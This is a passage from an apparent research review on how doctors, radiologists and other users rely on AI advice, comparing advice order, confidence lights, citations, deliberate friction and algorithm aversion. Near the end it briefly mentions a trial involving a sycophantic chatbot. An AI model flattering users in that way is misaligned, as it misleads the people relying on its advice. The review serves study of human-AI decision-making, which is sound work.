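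In the last two rows, which are more useful, reading first raised accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was right. Reading first therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 67% of the time (4 ÷ 6), though rounding could put that threshold anywhere from 50% to 83%. If the AI was as accurate on these findings as it was overall (94%), reading first lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points (0.94 × 2 − 0.06 × 4). The standard errors are large enough that the true effect could be zero.

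Reading the image first did little to help radiologists distinguish the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. When radiologists saw the AI's findings first, they agreed with 96% of its right answers and 38% of its wrong ones, a gap of 58 points. When they read the image first, the gap was 60 points.

When the AI was right, radiologists were less accurate if they read the image first because they raised more false alarms. When the AI correctly left a finding unflagged, they reported it anyway 6% of the time if they read first, compared with 4% if they saw the AI's findings first. When the AI correctly flagged a finding, they missed it 8% of the time if they read first, compared with 11%. The lower miss rate could favour reading first if a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm, although the difference in misses could easily be due to chance.

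### Loyalty to a first answer

The AI had little effect on the answers of the eight radiologists who read the images first. After seeing its output, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and they switched to its answer in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. Even if every change had been an improvement, their accuracy would have risen by only 0.7 percentage points.

The AI had more influence when radiologists saw its output with the X-ray than when they saw it after reading the image. This is clearest around the 60% confidence threshold, where findings had similar scores but only those above the threshold were flagged. The chance that a radiologist reported a finding jumped at the threshold by 24 percentage points when the output came with the X-ray and by 11 percentage points when it came afterward.

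Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice keeps the AI from influencing the first judgement, but it also gives people a position to defend. Fogliato and colleagues point to earlier research showing that people favour evidence for what they have already decided, and regret reversing a decision even when the reversal improves the result. Reopening a finished case also takes effort. *The Devil's Advocate*, which reports an experiment with 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine, adds that advice given after a judgement invites a direct comparison, and that senior experts in particular may feel a contradiction as a threat to their professional identity. Under-reliance is therefore a likely side effect of showing the AI's advice second.

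The radiologists also had good reason to ignore some of the advice. The earlier readers judged about 48% of the AI's flags to be wrong. Radiologists who saw the AI's findings after reading the image rejected 35% of the flags, so they were not too sceptical of flags overall.

The radiologists had much less reason to ignore the AI when it flagged nothing. It missed only about 16 of the 91 findings that were present, yet the published rates imply that each radiologist who saw the AI's findings after reading the image reported about 94 findings that it had not flagged. At least four in five of those reports must have been wrong, judged by the earlier readers' verdict. When told that the AI disagreed, the eight radiologists together withdrew 18 of roughly 770 such reports.

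Sticking to a first answer can explain only part of this, because radiologists with AI-before each reported about 82 findings the AI had not flagged. The standard used to judge the reports is also questionable, because the researchers favoured X-rays on which the earlier readers had disagreed. Several of those readers probably agreed with some of the reports counted as wrong.

### Time and second opinions

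Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. The margin of error on the difference is more than 80 seconds, so the experiment could not have reliably detected an increase as small as the 14 to 17 seconds that AI-after added for lay participants in the alien-medicine experiments. Radiologists who read first also tended to spend little time on the AI's output afterwards, which keeps the added time low, but only because they made little use of the advice.

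Radiologists could also mark a finding for a colleague's opinion. When they reported something that the AI had not flagged, they asked for a second opinion 11% of the time with AI-before and 6% with AI-after. For findings that needed immediate care, the rates were 22% and 9%. Radiologists with AI-before seem to have treated disagreement as a reason for doubt even when they kept their answer. In a real clinic, a colleague might catch the error, a benefit that the accuracy scores don't measure. These rates are imprecise, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

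### Doctors with a chatbot as first or second opinion

Doctors changed their minds much more readily in a later trial. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in npj Digital Medicine, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American doctors work through up to six written cases in an hour. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. They listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and next steps.

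| | Average score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% | – |
| AI-before (27 doctors) | 85% | 631 |
| AI-after (43 doctors) | 82% | 688 |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median. Neither scores nor times differed significantly between the two orders. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, AI-after took 92 seconds longer than AI-before, a significant difference. Doctors with AI-before scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

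The doctors who answered first still gained a lot from the AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. They were less attached to their first answers than the radiologists were, possibly because they had to decide explicitly whether to keep or revise each answer with a written comparison in front of them, and because adding a diagnosis to a list is easier than admitting that a reading was wrong. The trial did not test these explanations separately.

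Answering first also affected the AI. Doctors with AI-after pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, and the AI was supposed to ignore them until it had done its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of AI-after cases. With AI-before, where the AI had not seen any answers, its list included all three diagnoses from a comparable doctor in only 3% of cases. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation may just be seeing their own answers repeated. A designer could avoid this by giving the AI the doctor's answers only after it has completed its analysis.

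Everett and colleagues did not score right and wrong advice separately, so the trial can't show whether making doctors judge first reduced over-reliance. The AI scored at least as well as the doctors it was helping, so they probably had little to gain from relying on it less. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that clinicians benefited more from seeing the AI's output with the case than from judging first.

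### What ophthalmologists said about efficiency

At Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, ophthalmologists screen diabetic patients for retinopathy, which can cause blindness. An AI labels each retinal image green, yellow or red according to how many small bleeds and damaged vessels it detects. In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) found that when every image was green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. With ten images per patient, that saves up to 100 seconds.

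The AI detects only signs of retinopathy, so doctors who save seconds on images labelled green may miss other diseases. One doctor recalled a large tumour in a green image.

The researchers then showed six ophthalmologists a prototype that combined three changes:

- It hid the AI's labels until the doctor had entered a diagnosis.
- It asked doctors to justify in writing any abnormality they reported.
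- It showed them the AI's finding when they had reported nothing and the AI had detected something.

Three of the six radiologists thought their diagnoses could hardly get more accurate. The other three expected to be more accurate but slower. One, who used the labels to avoid examining every image from scratch, said, "Efficiency is king today." Another said of written justifications, "from an efficiency point of view—no thanks".

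Four of the six doctors did not mind losing the labels, mostly because they ignored them or looked at them only after reading the images. Hiding the labels would therefore slow down the doctors who rely on them and change little for the rest. This distributes the burden fairly if the aim is to reduce over-reliance, but the strongest objections will come from the system's keenest users.

Four doctors thought the third change would help most in catching missed details. It interrupts only when the AI has found something the doctor has not, so it should take less time than requiring a justification for every abnormality. Five of the six said it felt like being fact-checked. One, who distrusted the AI, compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive, but some welcomed the check.

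### Does lower rated usefulness mean lower use?

The veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's findings before reading the image rated the AI useful on 36% of images, compared with 17% for those who read the image first (p = 0.11). The gap was under 10 percentage points on the first five images and as large as 30 on the last five, so familiarity did not close it. Those who read the image first also gave lower ratings, on a seven-point scale, for how much the AI sped them up (2.5 against 4.2) and for willingness to use it at work (3.2 against 4.2), though the difference in willingness was not significant.

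These low ratings may be accurate, because an AI that changes only 70 of 10,560 answers is not very useful, whatever its potential. In that case, the ratings were low because people rarely used the advice during the experiment, and a design that got them to consider it might raise the ratings. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the advice second did use it, and 95% of them said they would use the tool in their daily work, compared with 96% of those who saw it first. Nearly everyone agreed, so the question could hardly have detected a difference, and doctors who volunteer for an AI study probably like AI to begin with.

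At the Danish hospital, four of the seven ophthalmologists interviewed valued the AI enough to use it regularly, while three found it too elementary. The doctors' opinions of the AI matched their use of it, but it's unclear from the interviews which came first. The position paper *The Challenge of Bias Mitigation in Clinical AI Decision Support*, by van Berkel, de Jong and colleagues, cites the ophthalmologist study for the claim that current bias-reducing designs "will result in frustration and abandonment" in settings like healthcare. The doctors' comments support the claim about frustration, but not the one about abandonment, because nobody had the prototype long enough to abandon it.

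Early reactions can also change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. When the AI detected a clot, they disagreed nearly 30% of the time at first but only about 13% of the time by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was reliable or become more deferential, and the disagreement rates don't show which. A low rating after 40 images is therefore a reason to worry about adoption, but it doesn't reliably predict whether radiologists will adopt the system.

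### What small groups of experts can show

Comments from six ophthalmologists can reveal a problem that experiments on the public would miss, such as the loss of a quick way to sort healthy patients from sick ones, but six people are too few to show how common an objection is. The ophthalmologists saw all three changes in one prototype, so their comments are also weak evidence about any single change.

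The trial with 70 doctors can rule out a large advantage for answering first. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.7-point advantage for answering first to a 7.6-point advantage for seeing the AI's advice first. The researchers planned for enough cases to detect a 10-point difference, so they could have missed a smaller but worthwhile one.

The veterinary experiment collected about 25,000 judgements, but from only 19 people, whose habits differed widely. Fogliato and colleagues estimated beforehand that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI, using a looser significance threshold than usual (p < 0.1). If radiologists vary as much as the team assumed, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold would require roughly 63 radiologists per group.

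Dropout adds to the uncertainty. The researchers selected 24 radiologists, and if they split them evenly, one left the AI-before group and four left the AI-after group. Only eight people remained in the AI-after group, so losing a few who were unusually open or hostile to the AI could account for much of the difference between the groups.

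## Doctors shown how likely a chatbot's diagnosis is to be right

A designer could tell doctors which advice looks doubtful, instead of making them answer first in every case, whether the AI is right or wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues put a traffic-light signal beside each of a chatbot's diagnoses, along with a figure for the chatbot's general accuracy. Doctors who saw these scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who didn't. Few of the other interventions raised overall scores. But half of the chatbot's advice was deliberately wrong, and the average score doesn't show whether doctors also rejected some good advice.

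### Trained doctors without the signal

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an earlier trial by the same group, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The other half got unaltered recommendations.

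Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). If the second group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it scored about 62% on the flawed ones (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), which means the flawed advice lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points.

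Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average effect includes those who didn't, so the damage was probably greater among those who read the flawed advice.

The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by an AI's errors after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped. Studies of training for students have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson in AI literacy improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But it cites a 2025 paper titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*.

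A course can teach doctors that chatbots make mistakes and what those mistakes tend to look like, but not whether a particular diagnosis is wrong.

### A traffic light for each diagnosis

In the 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone got three flawed recommendations. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, doctors in the treatment group saw two extra things when they opened the chatbot's panel:

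- At the top was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions.
- Below it was a confidence rating for that particular recommendation, coloured red, orange or green.

Three language models supplied the rating: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but under 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

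Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.6-point advantage runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be anything from slight to large. The central estimate is roughly half the 14-point loss from flawed advice in the earlier trial, though that trial involved a different chatbot and different doctors.

The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it works like a uniform warning. It is also hard to interpret, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what a score of 85% on a general knowledge test is supposed to mean to an everyday user. In this trial the figure didn't reflect the accuracy of the advice, only half of which was sound. The treatment group saw the figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects, but the traffic light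 is the more likely source of any improvement in telling sound advice from unsound.

### Why a signal that varies can do more than a warning

A signal that varies by case can directly help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, whereas a uniform warning can help only by prompting them to check. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separately measures the losses from failing to make this distinction and the losses from following an AI too often or too rarely.

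Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor working alone would be right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. A doctor who always follows the AI gets 80 cases right. If a general warning leads the doctor to ignore the AI in 23 cases chosen more or less at random, the total falls to about 75 (77 × 0.8 + 23 × 0.6).

Suppose instead that a red light comes on for 15 of the AI's 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones. The doctor again ignores the AI in 23 cases, this time the ones with a red light. The doctor gets 72 cases right by following the AI when the light is off and about 14 right by working alone when it is on, for a total of about 86. Reliance on the AI falls by as much as it did with the warning, but the doctor gets ten more cases right.

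A less accurate light could do harm. Let p be the AI's accuracy, h the doctor's accuracy alone, t the share of wrong answers that get a red light and f the share of right answers that get one. Ignoring the AI on red improves accuracy only if

(1 − p) × t × h > p × f × (1 − h)

The left side is the share of cases in which the doctor corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which the doctor rejects a right answer and gets the case wrong. With the doctor and the AI in this example, a light that comes on for three-quarters of the errors helps as long as it comes on for fewer than 28% of right answers. The limit falls as the AI improves, to about 6% if the AI is right 95% of the time.

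The errors in Qazi and colleagues' trial may have been unusually easy for the light to flag, because the researchers planted them in GPT-5.1's answers. In a clinic, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and a model that recommends a wrong diagnosis may well rate it highly too. The other two models offer some protection, but they could make the same mistake. A fair test would use errors that the chatbot made unprompted.

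### What a single average leaves unknown

The trial's abstract gives only a combined result for all six cases. Because the advice was wrong in half of them, the 7.6-point overall gain equals half of the gain on those cases minus half of any loss on the others. The gain must therefore exceed the loss by 15.2 points, but the abstract doesn't show how large either was.

| Loss when advice was sound | Gain when advice was flawed | Break-even AI accuracy | Net change if the AI were right 90% of the time |
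|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15.2 points | None | +1.5 points |
| 2 points | 17.2 points | 90% | −0.1 points |
| 5 points | 20.2 points | 80% | −2.5 points |
| 10 points | 25.2 points | 72% | −6.5 points |

If the lights lowered doctors' scores by more than about two points on cases where the chatbot's advice was sound, they would lower overall scores with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. But they could instead have raised scores on those cases, by reassuring doctors who would otherwise have rejected good advice. The lights would then help however accurate the chatbot was. Separate average scores for the three cases with sound advice and the three with flawed advice would mostly show which happened.

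Alternatively, the red lights may simply have discouraged doctors from using the chatbot's advice. Because half of the advice was wrong, this might have raised their scores without making them any better at telling good advice from bad. As a rough guide, if doctors in the earlier trial averaged 73% with half-flawed advice, those who ignored the chatbot completely would have needed to score about 81% unaided to gain 7.6 points. The American doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 75% without AI, on different cases. Ignoring the chatbot could therefore plausibly explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it.

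The doctors were free not to use the chatbot, so records of who opened its panel, and how often, would measure adoption better than a questionnaire. But the registry record, as Syfrah (2026) reproduces it, lists only two outcomes, the reasoning score and the accuracy of the doctor's top diagnosis. Neither measures chatbot use or how long the doctors took. A red light that sends a doctor back through the whole case could add several minutes, which would be tolerable in a 75-minute session with six cases but much less so in a busy clinic.

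Doctors earned one point for each plausible diagnosis or relevant finding, 18 points for choosing the best top diagnosis, and 9 for choosing a reasonable one. A 7.6-point difference could therefore come from a small number of changed top diagnoses or from better supporting arguments throughout, and the changed diagnoses would matter more to patients.

### Telling people about errors, or about their responsibility

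Companies that can't rate each piece of advice often give users instructions instead. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two such instructions on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that scored everyone's suitability. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles.

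Everyone read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
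|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| Seconds on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32* | 18 |
| Right applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Self-rated decision quality (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26* | 4.16 |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with basic instructions. The warning led to more checking on some measures, but it didn't significantly improve people's choices. The message about responsibility changed neither checking nor choices, even though people who read it said they felt more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments already expect someone to judge their work, so such a message would add little.

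People who opened more of the detailed pages chose better applicants, but using a warning to get people to check more may not have the same effect, because careful people probably check more and also choose better for other reasons. On the second job, the only significant increases in checking were in the transcripts of a chatbot's personality interviews, which people didn't need to open to find the planted errors.

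The task was also too easy to show much improvement, since every group averaged more than four right choices out of five. Each group had only about 30 people, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

The warning did not obviously make participants take longer. On the first job, warned participants spent 231 seconds on the profiles and transcripts, compared with 310 for those with basic instructions (both figures are sums of average times). The two groups spent about the same time on the second job. Warned participants seem to have spread their attention over more pages instead of working longer.

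Participants rated their own decisions more highly, but part of the increase only reflects that they had checked more, or thought they had. Two of the four questions used for the rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked. A company that surveyed its recruiters after issuing such a warning might mistake greater confidence for better decisions.

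### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

A citation seems more informative than a warning because it points to specific evidence for a specific answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 doctors working in dermatology used citations. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA. This system uses a language model to search medical guidelines and a textbook, and cites the passages it relied on. The doctors had to mark whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own.

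The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% without CORA to 82.6% with it. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and only one of the 46 doctors did worse with CORA. They would probably have scored higher by accepting all of CORA's answers, because the published rates imply that it was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three doctors had rated the citations.

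Chanda and colleagues then looked at the 219 decisions in which either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. In these cases, whether the final answer is right depends on whether the doctor follows the AI.

| Doctor's view of the citations | Switched to CORA when it was right | Switched away from a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
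| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When doctors saw support for the chatbot's advice, they were 43 percentage points more likely to accept it if it was right and 57 points more likely to accept it if it was wrong. They rejected wrong advice 92% of the time when they saw no support and 35% of the time when they did. Doctors who were convinced by a citation accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

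The citations helped somewhat to distinguish CORA's right answers from its wrong ones, but not enough to identify when doctors should keep their own answer. In these disagreements, doctors saw support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. CORA was right in 84% of the cases where they saw support (121 of 144) and in 67% of those where they saw none (50 of 75). Since one of the two answers was always right, doctors would have done better on average by switching to CORA's answer whether or not they saw support for it.

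The cue could be misleading. Doctors ended up right in 141 of the 219 decisions. They would have been right in 146 if they had switched whenever they saw support and never otherwise, and in 171 if they had accepted all of CORA's answers. Doctors treated a missing citation as a reason to reject CORA's answer, but it only justified being less confident in it. When they did see support, it gave them little protection against wrong answers.

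This happened even though the doctors had to inspect the evidence before deciding, a step that ought to help. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Doctors who check such a passage may feel they have verified the answer, especially when some sentences are highlighted as relevant, as they were here.

These figures don't prove that citations caused the doctors to give in. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have rated the passages more generously. No group saw the answer without citations, and the 35% comes from only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The gain in overall accuracy may also be partly due to doctors reconsidering their answers, since every doctor got another chance to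 answer.

To test the effect of the citations, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, only match its subject or contradict it, and comparing these with answers that have no citation. They also suggest that clinical systems flag cases where the search found only weak evidence and show whether a source establishes the answer or is just on the same topic. The software making that judgement would have to be accurate, as a traffic light would, because each time it wrongly labelled a relevant-looking passage as proof, it would give doctors another reason to abandon a right answer.

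## When users resist the intervention: added friction in chatbots and design tools

The doctors who used CORA had to judge its citations before they could answer. Outside an experiment, people can click through such friction (effort or delay added on purpose) without reading, switch it off or open another tool. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a research survey, warns that users may mistake badly timed friction for a malfunction and use the tool less. Few studies have tested this by watching what people do when they are free to stop using the tool.

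Researchers measure adoption in four ways, which don't always agree:

- Ratings after a session record how useful, tiring or annoying people found the system.
- Stated intention records whether they say they would use it again.
- Choice records whether they pick the system when they could use something else.
- Continued use records whether they are still using it weeks later.

The experiments on meal planning, veterinary X-rays and doctors using a chatbot relied on the first two. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action, so ratings and behaviour can differ. Someone may use a chatbot daily to save time despite distrusting it, or admire a careful one but never use it.

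### Six ways to make a chatbot harder to use

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six versions of a chatbot, each adding a different friction to every exchange. Each of the 24 participants wrote one paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each version, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one with no AI. The topics were essay questions such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs.

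| Friction | What it did | Rise in sense of ownership (5-point scale) | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied at about half its length | 1.92 | 3.4 |
| User Echo | Made people draft their own response before seeing the AI's | 1.04 | 3.5 |
| Hold Reveal | Blurred the reply unless people held down four keys at once | 1.00 | No more than usual |
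| Timer Lockout | Showed the reply for 15 seconds at a time and blocked copying | 1.21 | No more than usual |
| Less is More | Gave one sentence per reply | 1.38 | 6.0 |
| Elenchus | Replied only with questions | 2.25 | 3.4 |

With the ordinary chatbot, people sent 2.1 prompts per task and rated their ownership of the paragraph at 2.0 out of 5. All six frictions raised that rating but also significantly increased workload, frustration and time. People took 3.15 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot. Think Multiplier added 3.41 minutes and Elenchus added 2.96.

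On average, writing with any of the frictions also took longer than writing with no AI, which gave people the strongest sense of ownership (4.7). For a paragraph this short, the frictions used up all the time the AI might have saved. They would probably compare better on a longer document, where an AI saves more work, or after some practice, since people used each friction only once.

People adapted to the added friction. With Less is More, one participant assembled the argument piece by piece, asking in turn for a thesis statement, a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. With the two versions that hid the reply, people asked for shorter answers they could take in before the text disappeared. One participant gave up on the Timer Lockout's replies, saying, "I just wrote it myself."

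Other participants found ways around the friction. One met Think Multiplier's word minimum by adding strings of single letters to ordinary requests, although the software was supposed to reject padding. Another pasted the AI's earlier replies into new prompts. Both put in extra effort without doing the extra thinking, and a designer who tracked only prompt length would have counted them as successes.

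Participants mostly complained that the features weren't worth the trouble. One objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words", and another said of the Timer Lockout that "the only use for that would be to frustrate" people. Elenchus's questions helped someone who was still looking for ideas but annoyed someone who had already settled on an argument and wanted supporting facts. In interviews, many participants said they would like to turn such features on and off to suit the task.

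The study used ratings and logs from a single hour, and participants could not switch from a chatbot with added friction to the ordinary one. It also included no wrong advice, so it shows the drawbacks of the added friction but not whether it reduces over-reliance.

### Why more prompts don't mean more willingness

Friction might be easier to accept if it is removed once people have done some work. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind of friction with 398 people who wrote an essay on the four-day working week. In the version called Engage-to-Unlock, the chatbot began as a tutor and would write text for people only after their draft contained a position and an argument for it. People in this group spent longer on the essay than those with a standard chatbot and reported more effort. They then spent less time on a second task, checking eight AI-written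 passages for errors without AI help, and found errors about as accurately. Total time did not differ significantly between the groups.

This suggests that added friction can move effort to an earlier stage without increasing the total. But participants earned a flat $30 for a session of about an hour, so some may have planned to spend a fixed amount of time and hurried through the second task because the first had taken longer. If so, the time saving would not appear in ordinary work.

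Su and colleagues also found that people using Engage-to-Unlock sent more prompts than the other groups with AI, which they describe as continued active use. But prompt counts are a poor measure of willingness to use a system. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) compared four versions of a programming tutor. Students sent 11.1 queries per problem to a tutor that asked guiding questions without having seen the problem, and between 4.1 and 5.1 to the other three, probably because they needed more exchanges to make progress. The same reason probably explains the six prompts per paragraph with Less is More, where each reply was only one sentence long.

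### The designer who wanted none of it

Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, gave six designers an AI tool for generating ideas. Each designer had seven minutes to respond to each of four briefs for a student-support product, first with ordinary output and then with three kinds of friction:

- Physical friction hid every second word of the AI's idea.
- Temporal friction revealed the words one at a time.
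- Semantic friction replaced the idea with a cryptic metaphor.

Some designers made use of these obstacles. They picked keywords out of the broken text and came up with their own ideas while the words slowly appeared. One treated the metaphors as a "mini-game", connecting a labyrinth with a maze and then with a game app.

A product designer with two years' experience had copied the AI's output verbatim when it was available in full. She rejected all three frictions, saying, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on." A second designer coped at first but gave up on the metaphors. Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the people who most need friction may be the least likely to accept it.

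They connect this with reactance, the resistance people feel when something seems to take away a freedom they value, in this case the freedom to work quickly. Unlike ordinary dislike of extra work, reactance should depend on feeling controlled, so even a restriction that adds little work could provoke it, and a way to bypass the restriction could relieve it. The Timer Lockout in Chen and Gero's study partly fits this idea, since it raised frustration almost exactly as much as Think Multiplier did, although it added less time. But losing a text halfway through reading it is annoying in itself, so the comparison can't isolate reactance.

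Six designers are far too few to establish that people with a low tolerance for ambiguity are more likely to resist friction. Before the session, the researchers judged from interviews that two of the six had a low tolerance, and these were the two who resisted. That match would happen by chance one time in 15, and the same team judged both tolerance and resistance. All six also met the frictions in the same order, so the second designer may have been tired by the time the metaphors were introduced.

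The claim about who needs friction most is based on one person, and copying ideas for an app isn't over-reliance, because no idea was right or wrong. The Danish ophthalmologists give the claim some support, since those who used the AI's labels to save time stood to lose the most when a prototype hid them. The ratings in the meal-planning experiment are evidence against the claim, because forcing functions didn't significantly lower them among people who get little enjoyment from thinking.

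### Algorithm aversion

People may also abandon an AI because they have seen it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with about 2,370 participants. In the first, people played admissions officers who predicted how well MBA students would do. Some saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 predictions and saw how they had done, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own on ten more students would determine their pay.

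This experiment measured whether people chose to use the model when money was at stake. Relying on the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, both here and in the three other experiments that made the comparison. Most people who watched both forecasters saw the model do better, but even those who did were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. That difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments.

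Seeing mistakes also lowered confidence in the model more than confidence in people. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Inflated expectations may partly explain this. In a task ranking the 50 American states by airline passengers, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank about 30 exactly right, but it got 6.

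Aversion to algorithms isn't universal. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is compatible with the aversion found in the 2015 experiments, because most participants in those experiments who had not seen the model perform chose to use it.

People were much more willing to use a model when they could adjust its predictions slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Only 32% chose to use a model whose predictions they could not change, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In a second, larger experiment, 47% chose the fixed model, compared with 71% when people could adjust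 it by 10 or by 5 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust it by only 2.

A third experiment tested whether this acceptance lasted once people had experience with the model. After ten predictions and a report of how far off they had been, more than 80% of people in every group still chose to use the model in some way, usually with adjustments. Of those who had been able to adjust it in the first round, 30% were willing to use it unaltered in the second, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. The second round followed within minutes, so this isn't evidence that people would keep using the model over time.

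Most AI advisers already let people overrule the advice, but friction restricts how people get it. The 2016 results suggest giving users a little control over this too, perhaps by letting them skip the friction a few times a day or choose between waiting for the advice and answering first. Nobody has tested whether what held for control over predictions also holds for control over friction.

### Could warnings put people off in the same way?

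The 2016 experiments are weak evidence that telling people about a model's errors is enough to put them off using it. All participants first read that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and only 32% and 47% chose the fixed version, whereas most people in the earlier experiments chose a model they knew little about. But the tasks differed, and the 2016 experiments had no comparison group that didn't read the statement. The statement was also much more specific than a line saying that a chatbot can make mistakes. It gave a number that may have sounded bad, and nothing told people that their own predictions would be further off.

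A warning could even help a system keep its users by lowering their expectations before its first mistake. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also raises the possibility that people read a warning as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. In the trial that provides the best direct evidence, a banner above a sycophantic chatbot made people only slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again.

Interventions that succeed in helping users catch errors could cause more aversion to the AI than warnings do. Users seldom learn how a decision turned out, so they mostly learn of the AI's errors by catching them. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 100 cases, and a forcing function raises the number a user notices from two to six. The AI now seems to the user to be right 94% of the time instead of 98%. That estimate is closer to the true 90%, and it is a problem only if the user stops using an AI that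 still does better than they would alone, reacting as many of Dietvorst's participants did. No friction experiment has followed people for long enough to show whether this happens.

### Does the effect fade, or the resentment grow?

Almost everything known about these interventions comes from people's first hour with them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they get used to an algorithm. They propose splitting the effect of advice at any given decision into two parts:

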